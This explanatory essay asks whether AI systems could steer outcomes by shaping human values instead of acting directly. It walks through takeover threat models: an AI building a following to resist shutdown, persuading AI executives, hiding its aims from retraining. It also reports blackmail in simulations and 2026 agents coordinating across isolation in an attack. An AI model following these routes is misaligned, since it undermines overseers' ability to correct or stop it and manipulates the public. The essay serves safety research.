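# Could an advanced AI steer human outcomes by shaping what people value?

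## Two ways an AI could bring about an outcome

AI safety researchers, who study how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause serious harm, have written a great deal about takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive control over humanity's future against people's wishes. A smaller literature considers whether an AI could change what people value, so that people bring about the outcome themselves. This possibility is of practical interest because so many people now talk to AI systems. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone.

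An AI has an aim if its behaviour reliably pushes toward some outcome. The AI need not be conscious or have feelings, and its designers may never have chosen the aim.

In *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, Katja Grace, who writes about the future of AI, imagines a new entity whose aim is for things to have red vertical stripes on them, near the letter X. Hardly anyone has a prior opinion about this. The aim is also fairly harmless, as a reader remarked in a comment on the piece on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. It would not be harmless for an AI to try to make all humans spend all their time on stripes.

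Suppose the AI controls money and machines. It could buy packaging plants and print stripes on every box, or break into web servers and add stripes wherever an X appears. This is direct action: the AI brings about the outcome through its own operations on computers, money, machines or other resources. People need not like the stripes or know where they come from. The causal chain is short:

AI → world

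The AI could also leave the boxes alone and work on the people who design them. Grace suggests a flag or logo with stripes and an X that stands for some cause likely to catch on, a new emoji, or the slang word "Xax" for anything that happens near red vertical stripes. A system that talks to billions of people every day could mention the stripes as if everyone liked them, or imply that elites do. If enough people acquire the taste, sign painters and parents decorating a nursery will make the stripes unprompted. This is indirect influence: the AI brings about the outcome by changing what people believe, decide or value, so that they produce it. In the version that runs through values, the chain is:

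AI → values → decisions → world

Shaping what people value takes more steps than producing the outcome directly, so it can fail at more points. People may hear the message and keep their old tastes, or acquire the new taste and never act on it. But the AI needs no factory, and once the taste spreads, the AI may not need to do anything more, because people who love stripes will keep making them and teach others to do the same.

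### Beliefs, decisions and values

The AI could also act at other points in the chain. It could change a belief by convincing shopkeepers that striped boxes sell better. It could change a single decision by persuading a print-shop manager to approve one striped poster. Or it could change a value by bringing people to find the stripes beautiful or sacred.

A value is something a person cares about for its own sake and uses to judge outcomes. Values change more slowly than opinions. A preference is a ranking of options, and it can change because a person's beliefs or values changed. For example, a shopkeeper who expects striped boxes to sell better and a devotee who considers stripes sacred both prefer a striped box to a plain one. If they both read a report that striped boxes sell badly, only the shopkeeper's preference would reverse.

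Choices are therefore weak evidence of values. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, arguing that preferences fail to capture the rich meaning of human values, some of which may not be comparable on a single scale. Researchers also use the word "preference" differently. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) define it as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that produces a liking or disliking. That definition covers both the devotee's reverence and a passing fancy, so a finding of "preference change" in their sense may not be about values.

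Experiments on persuasion mostly measure attitudes, which are narrower than values. An attitude is a stated degree of agreement with a position. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its university partners tested 19 AI models on more than 700 political issues with over 76,000 participants, and AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes what they studied as political attitudes. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, asked people to place themselves on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, and then gave them the chance to commit themselves in principle and to commit money. The scale records an attitude and the commitments record single decisions. Either could change while the person's values stayed the same, for instance if the person learned what a policy costs.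 *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, makes a similar distinction. One category in its classification scheme covers changes to a user's sense of right and wrong that do not reflect the user's authentic values, and another covers actions that do not express those values.

Changing people's values has the most far-reaching effects, partly because values apply so broadly. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) points out that attitudes usually concern particular objects or situations, whereas values hold across situations and serve as standards for selecting actions, policies and people. On his account, people rank their values by importance, and most choices involve a trade-off among several. If one value moves up the ranking, any later choice in which it competes with another can come out differently, including choices that nobody had in mind when the influence took place.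 Some beliefs are comparably broad, such as a belief about whom to trust, but a person can discover that such a belief is false and discard it by her own standards.

This is harder with values, because a person's values are part of what she judges by. Someone whom an AI has led to love red stripes will approve of a striped city and say that the AI served her well. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that if a system learns from people's choices but its own operation forms their preferences, then satisfying those preferences shapes people "rather than serving them". *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) similarly argues that where an AI can alter the intensity or ordering of preferences, a purchase alone no longer shows that the buyer is better off. The stronger the AI's influence, the more one needs other evidence, such as endorsement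 on reflection, the ability to reverse the change, and independent measures of well-being.

A person whose preferences have been changed can sometimes still object to the change. Franklin and colleagues stress that people have meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences (someone can harbour a racist instinct and wish to be rid of it), and also preferences about how their preferences form. The convert might still be angry to learn how she came to love stripes, unless the influence changed her meta-preferences too.

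Grace allows that humans may have the same deep values across time and place. Her argument is about what she calls superficial changes, in what people "instrumentally or contingently want or create". By the definitions above, many of these are changes of preference.

### Planned influence and by-products

So far, the AI has promoted stripes on purpose. Now suppose an image generator has no aim involving stripes, but an accident in its training data leads it to put faint red stripes in many of its pictures. People see millions of these pictures, and after some years stripes look normal and pictures without them look bare. The taste for stripes has spread as it did before, but neither the AI nor anyone else planned it.

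*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes intent from incentive. It attributes intent to a system that can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, without making a claim about minds or moral status. Planned influence is influence with intent in this sense. An incentive is a weaker condition, which exists when changing people would raise the reward the system receives in training, or more formally when a path runs from the system's actions to its reward through some change in a person. The paper's example is a recommender system, the software that picks what a user sees next, which is rewarded for time spent watching. Drawing users into a long video series can increase its reward because people dislike abandoning something they have already put hours into. The system need not represent this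 fact anywhere, because training strengthens whatever behaviour raised the reward.

An AI has an influence incentive when changing people would help it do better on its objective, whether or not anyone intended this. The AI may still have too little data or capacity to exploit the incentive. AIs can also influence people without one. Language models learn manipulative habits of speech by imitating human text that contains them, and *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* cites evidence that people's language is drifting toward the models' patterns, which could happen even if the models were never rewarded for it.

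Which of these happened may matter little to the person whose tastes have shifted, but it matters a good deal to anyone trying to prevent such shifts. A search for hidden plans could catch the AI with the flag and the slang word, but it would miss the image generator, which has no plan to find. The cases are also hard to tell apart in practice, because inspectors cannot directly read a language model's objective or its picture of the world.

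### Persuasion and manipulation

Both planned and unplanned influence can work through persuasion or manipulation. Persuasion changes a person's mind by giving reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation does so by bypassing or exploiting their judgment. For example, an AI persuades if it argues openly that stripes are beautiful and accepts no for an answer, but manipulates if it plays on a lonely user's fear of exclusion until he hangs up a striped flag. Akbulut and colleagues instead use "persuasion" for any influence on belief or behaviour, and treat manipulation as the harmful part of it. They use "rational persuasion" for the kind that succeeds only if the evidence withstands scrutiny.

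Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts the main proposals into three families, each of which has trouble with familiar cases. The first defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. If that means hidden influence, the definition excludes nagging and guilt trips, which are obvious to the target. If it means any non-rational influence, the definition includes graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. The second family defines manipulation as trickery, which fits Iago but has trouble with peer pressure, while the third defines it as pressure, which leaves out pure misdirection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also calls the line between manipulation and rational persuasion contentious in practice. Some cases clearly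 fall on one side, but much of what a chatbot does in an ordinary conversation lies in between.

An AI could steer people's choices with true statements, so checking whether it told the truth is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that patients more often choose an operation when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% fatality rate, though the two figures are equivalent. An AI could also be selective about which facts it reports. For example, it could accurately say that several admired designers love red stripes and leave out the many who can't stand them.

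*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI argued for conspiracy theories under an instruction to provide only accurate information. Belief in the conspiracies still rose. The AI could not fabricate evidence, but it could stress suggestive facts, drop context, and combine true claims to imply a false conclusion, a practice known as paltering. The instruction did weaken the effect, so a truthfulness rule gives some but not complete protection. It may give less against changes in taste, such as a new liking for stripes, because a taste can't be compared with a true answer the way a factual belief can.

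### Where the two routes meet

The AI might hire a painter. Spending the money is direct action on a resource, and changing what the painter decides to do is indirect influence. This influence doesn't depend on changing the painter's values, and he may still dislike the stripes he is paid to paint. Tricking or threatening someone into a single act is similar. A person who gives in to blackmail, for example, acts against values they still hold. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces a report by the AI company Anthropic on simulated scenarios in which models from several developers sometimes chose blackmail when they faced obstacles to their goals.

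These cases are indirect influence by the definitions above, because the outcome depends on a human decision. But their effects are more like those of direct action. The painter stops painting when the AI stops paying, and a blackmailed official who escapes the threat will probably try to undo what he did. People whose values have changed keep acting on them without payment or threats.

The two routes also overlap because direct action on the world can change what people value without any argument. If an AI builds enough striped boxes, some people will grow fond of them. Franklin and colleagues describe preference and behaviour as causes of each other, with the surrounding environment shaping both. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that any system that structures how people interact affects what they come to want. A single plan may also combine the routes, for instance by winning supporters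 first and then using their money to buy the packaging plant.

### Five views and three questions

Grace thinks an AI that is more capable than most people but unable to take over the world is more likely to shape people's values than to act directly. Others think direct action is the greater danger, because an AI with enough power would not need anyone's agreement. A third group expects ordinary training and commercial pressure to lead AIs to influence people's values without any plan to do so. Some people favor an oracle, an AI that only answers questions or gives advice while people take every action. They consider this design safer, although an oracle could still shape what people value. Finally, some philosophers deny that changing people's values is always wrong. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that values are malleable by nature and that an AI that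 blocked legitimate change would also do harm.

These views differ on three questions of fact. The first is whether conversation with an AI can change people's values, not only their moral ratings. Teng and colleagues shifted the moral ratings of 53 participants, and the effects were still present two weeks later. The second is whether the effects found in experiments on individuals add up across a society, where people also hear from each other and from rival sources. The third is whether anyone could detect such influence in time to object to it.

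## The view that shaping values is the likelier route

Much of the writing on takeover assumes that an AI with unusual aims would hide them, behave well, and wait until it was strong enough to seize control. In *Partial value takeover without world takeover* (April 2024), Katja Grace asks whether waiting would be worth it. An AI that keeps quiet gets nothing in the meantime and may never become strong enough. If it started promoting its aims now, as in her red stripes example, it could have a much higher chance of achieving a small part of them.

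### Why a weak AI would turn to influence

People's surface tastes are always changing. In Grace's examples, people in one period want eleven children and a big house shared with their kin, and in another they want a quiet condo and cushions that look like cats. The same person might admire glory or humility depending on when they were born. An AI that tried to shift these tastes would only be adding to changes that happen anyway.

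Grace applies the same reasoning to herself. If she liked something weird, she would do better to write a blog post about it than to say nothing and seek power by other means. She guesses that this holds for anything with power between her own and that needed to take over the world, which she thinks is arguably a wide range.

The main reason is that seizing power takes so much effort and so many resources, which Grace discussed two years earlier in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). She gives the example of wanting a good romance. Controlling the universe would help if it took no effort, but it is so hard to achieve that it makes no sense as a step toward romance or almost any other human goal. An AI might be better placed than a person to seize power, but the argument about takeover works only if its advantage is large enough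 to make a laughable plan the best one available. Grace also imagines AIs that try to maximize Amazon's market share, roughly within the law. People end up buying too much, but killing everyone is never the best way for the AIs to increase sales.

The same essay describes a world in which AIs own no property, cannot vote, are not paid, and are viewed with suspicion. They can still talk, and people read what they write. An AI that writes advertisements might satisfy the client while also slipping in material that slightly furthers its own aim. In Grace's scenario, the AIs are persuasive enough that people might willingly hand them power in response to claims that they are an oppressed minority. The main obstacle is that people widely understand what these AIs want.

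According to *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, the standard story of takeover requires an AI whose motives are at least partly about causing certain outcomes in the world. Planned influence over people's values requires such motives too, so an AI without them has no reason to choose either route.

### A small share against a small chance

Suppose an AI could either try to seize control of the whole future or gain a share of it through influence. If the value to the AI is proportional to the share it gets, a certain 1% of the future is worth as much as a 1% chance of all of it. Grace thinks people often reason as if the value jumped sharply once control became total.

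A failed attempt to seize control probably ends with people shutting the AI down, whereas if a slogan about stripes fails to catch on, the AI can try another. The figures below are invented, but they show how much this matters. Each campaign has a 10% chance of winning 1% of the future, and the gains from successful campaigns add up.

| Option | Average share of the future |
|---|---|
| One attempt at seizure with a 1% chance of success | 1% |
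| 20 campaigns, with no risk of shutdown | 2% |
| Up to 20 campaigns, with a 5% risk of shutdown after each | about 1.3% |
| Up to 20 campaigns, with a 20% risk of shutdown after each | about 0.5% |

The campaigns are more likely to succeed than the seizure as long as the risk of shutdown after each campaign stays below about 8%. So the argument depends on failed campaigns carrying little risk of shutdown, as well as on small changes being easy.

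A share of the future might not last, since other values compete with it. Grace replies that if one set of values eventually ends up with everything, the AI's values have some chance of being that set, and she isn't sure whether this chance is above or below 1%. By a standard result about gambling, a player who starts with 1 chip out of 100 and bets one chip at a time at fair odds, until one side has them all, has exactly a 1% chance of winning everything. That chance falls below 0.1% if the player has a 49% chance of winning each bet, and rises to about 4% if the player has a 51% chance. How much a small share is worth in the long run therefore depends on how well the value spreads compared with its rivals. A pretty pattern might do well, but a value that people find tiresome would probably die out once the AI stopped promoting it.

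The comparison also assumes that the AI is risk-neutral, meaning that it values a guaranteed 1% the same as a gamble that averages 1%. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which proposes paying AIs not to rebel, shows how much this assumption matters. A risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe would cooperate only in return for more than half the universe. It would also prefer attempting a takeover to gaining a 1% share through influence, so Grace's argument covers only AIs with a small chance of takeover.

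A risk-averse AI gets less out of each additional dollar. In Forethought's main example, the value the AI places on wealth of w dollars is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

This can never exceed 1, however rich the AI becomes, so a 50% chance of owning the universe is worth at most 0.5. A 51% chance of receiving $394 is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)), or slightly more than 0.5, so the AI would choose it. An AI like this could prefer even a very small gain through influence to a good chance at takeover.

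Forethought recommends training AIs to be risk-averse as a safeguard against rebellion, but warns that an AI that is too risk-averse would rather steal $10 with near certainty than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. Many small campaigns to change people's tastes would appeal to such an AI in the same way, because each offers a modest gain at low risk. Training an AI to be less inclined to seize control might therefore do little to stop it from influencing people, and could even make influence more attractive.

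Forethought and Grace make different assumptions about what a weak AI can do openly without being stopped. Forethought supposes that an AI that openly started making paperclips would soon be modified or shut down, so rebellion would be its only hope of making many. Grace supposes that an AI can openly promote odd aims and survive. Each may be right about different aims. No one would let a chatbot take over steel mills to make paperclips, but people might let one speak fondly of red stripes for years.

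For some aims, partial success is worth almost nothing. If an AI aims for a world in which nobody ever builds another AI, persuading 1% of researchers to quit achieves almost nothing, because the other 99% carry on. Even a one-in-a-million chance of full control would be worth more to this AI than the certainty of persuading that 1%. Influence also works poorly when the aim conflicts sharply with what people want. People could come to love stripes, but almost anyone could win an argument against someone urging them to turn every resource on Earth into paperclips.

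An AI that expects a stronger rival also has less reason to settle for a share. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that another AI will soon take everything and undo its work, a 1% share is worth only 0.1% on average, so a 0.5% chance of seizing control immediately looks better. Rivals and speed are central to the case that direct action is the greater danger. Grace says she hasn't thought about these matters a lot and doesn't claim to have settled them.

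### Support first, physical power later

An AI with an all-or-nothing aim could still use influence as a first step. In the "memetic cocoon", a scenario from 2025, an AI surrounds itself with human supporters before it seeks physical power. ("Memetic" refers to ideas that spread from person to person by copying.) Unlike Grace's AI, which tries to get people to share its aim, this one only needs people to oppose switching it off, and they may never learn what its aim is.

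The scenario assumes an AI that can plan over long periods, understands history and psychology in detail, and has its owner's permission to talk to a great many people. But it needs so much computing power that it can run in only a handful of data centres. It can't quickly make itself much smarter, and it can't seize infrastructure without a serious risk that someone will notice and shut it down.

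Such an AI depends on human consent because people control the buildings it runs in, and it cannot copy itself to somewhere safer. It needs support across society, since a legislature, an angry public or a foreign government could force the few employees who can switch it off to do so, even if the AI had won them over. It can seek that support with words and pictures, which cost far less than robots.

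Physical projects are most vulnerable near the beginning, so the AI would leave them until later. A half-built drone factory would attract attention before it could protect anyone. If the AI first gained a large following, earned a lot of money for its owner, and became something that parts of the economy relied on, then followers, shareholders and dependent businesses would each have a reason to resist a shutdown. Some of the people who would have objected to the factory might help to build it. By the time a government recognized the danger, acting on it could cause an economic crisis and harm millions of people who seem content. The AI would wait until it had this protection before seeking enough physical power to do without human support.

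A small precedent for part of this view came in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o and users who had grown attached to it demanded its return. Such attachment can protect a system even if it has no plan to influence people.

The campaign might provoke a shutdown. The scenario's author thinks it could avoid this, because people watch for overt threats more closely than for slow changes of opinion, and because a company that profits from the AI's popularity has reason to ignore the campaign. The outreach could also weaken people's wish to restrict it. But a mass movement on behalf of an AI would be hard to miss, and movements tend to produce counter-movements, so the claim that the campaign could avoid a shutdown is probably the weakest step in the argument.

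The author calls the scenario very uncertain and mainly doubts that AIs would spend long enough at the stage when they can sway a population but can't yet seize infrastructure safely. If that stage is short, a slow campaign would be pointless. For it to last, something would have to slow progress, such as a dead end in the design of AI systems, a steep rise in the computing power needed for each further gain, or effective containment. The scenario also works best if one AI, or a very few, stays well ahead of the rest. On a scale where 10 is most favorable to the scenario, the author gave the world of 2025 a 2 for this condition, and a 3 each for AIs' ability to plan and to influence people. These scores are subjective and about a year old.

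### Persuasion tools without an agent

AI might also change what people value when no AI has any aims. Daniel Kokotajlo made this case in *Persuasion Tools* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020). A persuasion tool helps its user change other people's minds. It might test which messages work, choose what people read, talk to them, or coach a person who talks to them. The aims come from the user, who could be a political party, a company or a government.

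Kokotajlo expected such tools to improve well before AI could do everything humans can. Some methods of persuasion work only when tailored exactly to a particular person, and a human persuader never gets enough attempts to find the right version. A system with records of millions of conversations with similar people might find it. It would also get faster and clearer feedback than past propagandists did. Small improvements could matter. His example is a tool that makes ideas spread at a 10% higher rate. If that advantage held in every round of sharing, an idea that started level with a rival would have 2.6 times the rival's audience after ten rounds and 6.7 times after twenty.

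He thought the most important effect would be on ideologies. Groups would use the tools to recruit outsiders and to protect their own members from doubt. Larger groups would have more money and data, and so better tools, which would leave the world with fewer and more powerful ideologies. A reader suggested that the number of ideologies might stay the same while each became harder to leave. He called this a good point and said he had perhaps been wrong to emphasize the number.

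Kokotajlo thought that progress would probably be gradual and slow, that defences would improve as well, and that society's ability to reason together would get worse, but not massively. He gave a 5% chance that this problem was more important than AI alignment, the work of making AIs pursue the aims that their developers intend. He was worried partly about the timing, because a society that reasons a little worse is less likely to notice other dangers from AI and may respond to them too late.

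He gave the post the subtitle "AI takeover without AGI or agency?", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means an AI as broadly capable as a person. A reader pointed out that the post described a factor that makes other disasters more likely, or a way for some humans to gain power over others. He conceded that the phrase had been a mistake. He still thought "takeover" could cover an extreme case, in which people use a tool on themselves and become ever more committed to some inhuman goal, but he called this a non-central example. An ideology that wins with the help of AI is not an AI takeover in the usual sense, however much it changes people's values. His argument gives reason to think large changes in values are more likely overall, but it doesn't show that an AI with its own aims would choose influence over force.

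### A few decision-makers

An AI might not need to change many minds. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that a modest advantage in persuasion could be enough if the AI used it on the right people. The essay responds to a friend of its author, who thinks power has something like an efficient market, where easy routes to it don't stay open for long. The friend also thinks society adapts. A hacker can suddenly take control of a computer, but people notice when something strange is happening and push back.

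In response, the essay cites Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon, who gained control of whole countries with only human abilities. An AI could pick an ambitious person and help them do the same. Luck played a part in those careers, and most people with such ambitions fail, so the essay suggests the AI could support several candidates and concentrate on those who make progress.

Backing many people would also raise the risk of exposure. Suppose an AI supports 50 people, each with an independent 2% chance of reaching power. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. But if each also has an independent 5% chance of exposing the scheme, the chance that at least one does is about 92%. Having many allies helps only if they are very discreet, or if exposure does the AI little harm.

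According to the essay, the most obvious targets are the heads of AI companies. They already expect AI to turn out well, and like anyone else they tend to think highly of what they helped to create. One of them could give an AI access to hundreds of millions of users. The essay bases its claim that people are open to this kind of influence partly on users who became delusional in conversations with chatbots, though it grants that these users are probably more likely than average to be mentally ill. They are weak evidence about how an executive with a board, advisers and competitors would respond.

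An executive could make the mistake the essay describes just by wrongly believing that the AI was trustworthy, without any change in his values. So the argument supports the claim that an AI would use indirect influence rather than direct action, but it doesn't particularly support the claim that the AI would do so by shaping people's values.

A commenter on the essay raises a problem for the wider view. Human minds evolved under strong pressure to persuade other people, but not to do mathematics, so an AI might surpass humans in mathematics and programming long before it did in persuasion. In that case, there may never be a long period in which an AI is very persuasive but too weak to act directly, because by the time it could win over a president, it might have quicker methods. The commenter is unsure that persuasion would come later, since language models already write persuasive arguments.

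Another commenter asks what an AI would do with power over people if it still needed them to run the economy. The reply is that it would convince everyone that alignment was solved, speed up the building of robots that could replace human workers, and then take over. Events happen in the same order as in the memetic cocoon, but the AI relies on a false belief about safety instead of a mass movement.

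### Influence in the open

If Grace is right, AIs with unusual aims might reveal themselves early, because a blog post or a new emoji can change people's values only if people see it. She concludes that we should perhaps expect less scheming, in which an AI hides its aims until it can act on them, and more powerful attempts to change prevailing values before any AI is capable of takeover. People might then see clumsy attempts by weak AIs first and learn from them.

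Grace writes that, at worst, people might also lose effectively everything of value before AIs were anywhere near taking over the world. But she isn't sure the outcome would be so bad. For example, an AI might slowly change all the symbols people use to communicate to satisfy some obscure urge of its own. If people went on enjoying their conversations, both sides might be better off.

Even open influence can be hard to recognize. People can see a striped flag without knowing that an AI is promoting it for reasons of its own. Some of the methods Grace lists, such as taking a value for granted in conversation, probably work better when nobody remarks on them. An AI also has reason to be open only while openness carries little risk. If developers retrained every model that showed an odd enthusiasm, they would stop the clumsiest attempts but also give any AI that could foresee the retraining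 a reason to hide its aims.

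## The view that direct action is the greater danger

People who consider direct action the greater danger think a strong AI would have neither the time nor the need for a slow campaign to shape tastes. They also think people stand to lose more from a seizure of power, because it would be harder to recover from than a change in culture. They can still accept that a weaker AI might gain something by shaping tastes.

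### Rivals and successors

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* credits the argument about time to Vladimir Nesov, who was objecting to the memetic cocoon scenario, in which an AI gathers human supporters before it seeks physical power. If there are quicker routes to takeover than mass persuasion, and many developers can build AIs able to use them, at least one of those AIs will probably try. An AI that spends years gaining supporters could then lose to one that takes a quicker route.

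Nesov compares how long an AI needs to take over with how long it has before a serious rival appears. He puts the second at months, because the leading companies were only months apart when he wrote. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival able to undo the AI's work has a 10% chance of arriving each month. A two-month plan then has an 81% chance of finishing first, and a two-year plan has an 8% chance. A two-month seizure with a one-in-ten chance of working would therefore succeed about as often as a two-year campaign that always works if no rival interrupts it.

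The AI's own developer may also build the rival, since developers keep training new models and a new model may have different aims from the old one. An AI that could design its successor would have a similar problem, because it might not know how to give a smarter system its own aims. Nesov concludes that an AI could have reason to attempt takeover quickly, before anything much smarter than people exists.

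The scenario's author answered that one AI could keep its lead if computing costs rose until only one company could pay for the best system.

A rival also might not undo everything. Developers train new models on text that people write, so a widespread taste might pass to the next model too. Time pressure is therefore a stronger objection to plans that depend on one particular AI staying in favour, such as the cocoon, than to Grace's red stripes, which could keep spreading after their promoter was gone.

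### An AI that needs nobody's consent

The cocoon scenario includes the concession that an AI able to seize infrastructure safely would prefer to do that. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, write about that kind of AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). The chapter on the conflict that would follow is titled "We'd Lose". Its topics, listed in the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6*, include how an AI stuck inside a computer could threaten anyone and whether even a superintelligence would need a long time to build a decisive technological lead.

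*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, considers this the strongest part of the book. It restates the argument as the claim that people lose if an AI can do anything that any human has ever done, can form long-term goals and carry out long plans, and has no particular preference for people living happily.

That conclusion doesn't depend on people coming to agree with the AI. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* lists abilities that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave such a system in the standard version of the argument. It could research better AI, break into software across the world, make a great deal of money, manipulate people, and plan well enough to avoid any attempt that people might notice and stop. Influence is therefore one of several tools, and an AI that lacked it could use the others.

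*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) describes a less exotic route to a similar position. In this scenario, AI tools help build better AI tools, and the profits pay for more research. AI systems come to outnumber people, who put them in charge of parts of the economy and the armed forces. If the systems could then coordinate, they might be able to take more power than anyone had given them.

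Even a powerful AI would need people for a while. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a speaker says that to become independent, AIs would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon and etch the silicon into chips. The speaker expects AIs to reach that point quite late, and thinks they couldn't carry out full human extinction before then. But an AI that needs people's work doesn't necessarily need their approval. It could pay or threaten miners to dig up the quartz without changing their values.

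The argument also depends on the assumption that a misaligned AI would be able to overthrow humanity. According to a review in Lawfare, whether it would succeed is one of the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave unsettled.

### What people could undo

A successful seizure of power could remove every means of correcting it, including the off switch, the courts and possibly the people who would object. Many writers therefore treat takeover as an existential risk, which on Bostrom's definition includes events that permanently destroy most of the potential for a good future. A change in culture usually leaves behind opponents, old books, foreign countries and children who dislike their parents' tastes, so a later generation could reverse it.

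But someone has to want to repaint it, and if the AI that promoted the stripes also talks to the children, the usual opposition might never form. The institutions through which people correct mistakes might also weaken. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen without an abrupt takeover. As AI replaces human labour and thought in the economy, culture and government, it can weaken people's means of controlling those systems, such as voting and consumer choice. Losing these controls slowly might be about as hard to reverse as a coup.

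The argument from irreversibility works best where people still have independent institutions and sources of opinion. Even without them, a slow change would give people more time to notice and object, perhaps years, whereas a successful seizure of power might be over before anyone outside the AI company knew about it.

### When takeover would be worth attempting

Whether an AI would choose direct action depends on what else it could do. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out this choice in *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*. An AI that plans ahead compares its best plan for takeover with its best alternative. Carlsmith describes the comparison in words, but one can also write it as a formula. The AI attempts takeover if

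p(A − I) + (1 − p)F > B

Here p is the AI's chance of success, and A is the value it places on the world it would control if it succeeded. I is how much it dislikes what it would have to do in the attempt, which Carlsmith calls inhibition. F is the value it places on a failed attempt, and B is the value it places on the best alternative, which could be a campaign of influence.

Suppose that being shut down is worth 0 to the AI and a successful takeover is worth 100. If influence is worth 20, the AI attempts takeover only when its chance of success is above 20%. If it dislikes hacking and killing enough to lower the value of a successful takeover to 50, the chance has to be above 40%. If influence is worth only 2 and the AI has no such dislike, any chance above 2% is enough.

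Readers of Carlsmith's essay disagree about B. One reader expects an AI's values to overlap so little with human values that anything short of takeover would be worth almost nothing to it. Another thinks lawful alternatives would be worth a lot. An AI could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services, and buy an enormous number of paperclips, whereas a war would waste resources and give other AIs a reason to fight back. This reader concedes that the argument doesn't cover a takeover in which people hand over control voluntarily.

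According to Carlsmith, the classic argument for AI risk avoids most of these details by assuming an AI that could take over very easily and in many different ways. The value of failure hardly matters because the AI is almost certain to succeed. Inhibitions hardly matter either, because an AI that refuses to kill or lie can probably find a plan that involves neither. Even a slight reason for takeover would be enough. Carlsmith recalls Bostrom's example of an AI that is told to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to keep checking that the paperclip exists. Takeover would look much less attractive if the attempt carried even a 1% risk of losing the paperclip.

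Whether an AI would choose direct takeover or influence depends partly on how many ways it has to do each. If it could take over only by breaking into data centres or lying to people, developers might manage to train it to do neither. But it could still influence people by telling them carefully selected truths, and it would be hard to train it not to do that without making it useless in conversation. Measures that make takeover harder might therefore leave influence as the AI's best option.

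In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith calls it disturbingly plausible that, if progress is very fast, the first superintelligent AI could overpower everyone else. He doesn't think this is certain, because slightly weaker AIs would already be securing computer systems and monitoring the new one, and other companies' AIs would be improving quickly too. Rivals would give an AI less time, as Nesov argues, but also less chance of success. Carlsmith warns against relying on other AIs to guard against a takeover, because they could join it or stop taking instructions.

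### Power over people and power to act

How much people would lose is a separate question from which route an AI would take. Bales distinguishes two kinds of power. The first is power over people, the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't. A basketball coach has this power over the players, but they consent to it and benefit from it. When power over people is illegitimate, Bales calls it domination. The second is power to do things, and Bales focuses on the capacity to build a good life, with food, shelter, friends and some meaning.

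An AI that gets people to love red stripes has power over them by this definition, because they paint walls they would have left plain. Whether this is domination depends on what makes power legitimate. Bales discusses one view on which power over people is domination unless the holder uses it for their benefit. The AI dominates people on this view, because it uses its power for the sake of the stripes. On another view, power is legitimate as long as people do benefit, so the AI might not be dominating them, since people in a striped city might be happy.

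They would also keep most of their power to act, since they would still have their homes, wages and friends and would still run the city. Bales briefly considers AIs that steer civilization by shaping people's preferences and beliefs. He says this isn't disenfranchisement, his term for humanity losing its influence over civilization's future, though he thinks it raises similar issues. Influence on values would take away people's power to act only if the new values led them to give it up. A reader of Carlsmith's essay imagines an extreme case, an ideology so contagious that people willingly starve to feed a growing robot economy.

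Direct action by an AI can take away people's power to act even if the AI controls no one. An AI that seized nearly all the land, energy and factories could leave people free to do whatever they liked with what was left, but that might not be enough to live on.

The two dangers also depend differently on how capable the AI is. Power over people is useful to an AI only within what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, where it is strong enough to control them but still benefits from their work or has something to fear from them. An AI above that zone would have little reason to control people, and presumably little reason to win them over. It might still want the resources they live on, but only if its goals were enormous and long-lasting, since modest goals require only modest resources. Bales considers the arguments for expecting AIs with such enormous goals speculative and the question unsettled.

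### What AI systems did in 2026

In 2026, companies and researchers disclosed harmful actions that AI systems took without permission. Most were technical acts on computer systems. In July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, describes several weeks of coordination between agents in separate training runs and evaluations.

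An August report by Britain's AISI included an attempt to influence a person. An AI tried to pressure a software maintainer, who refused.

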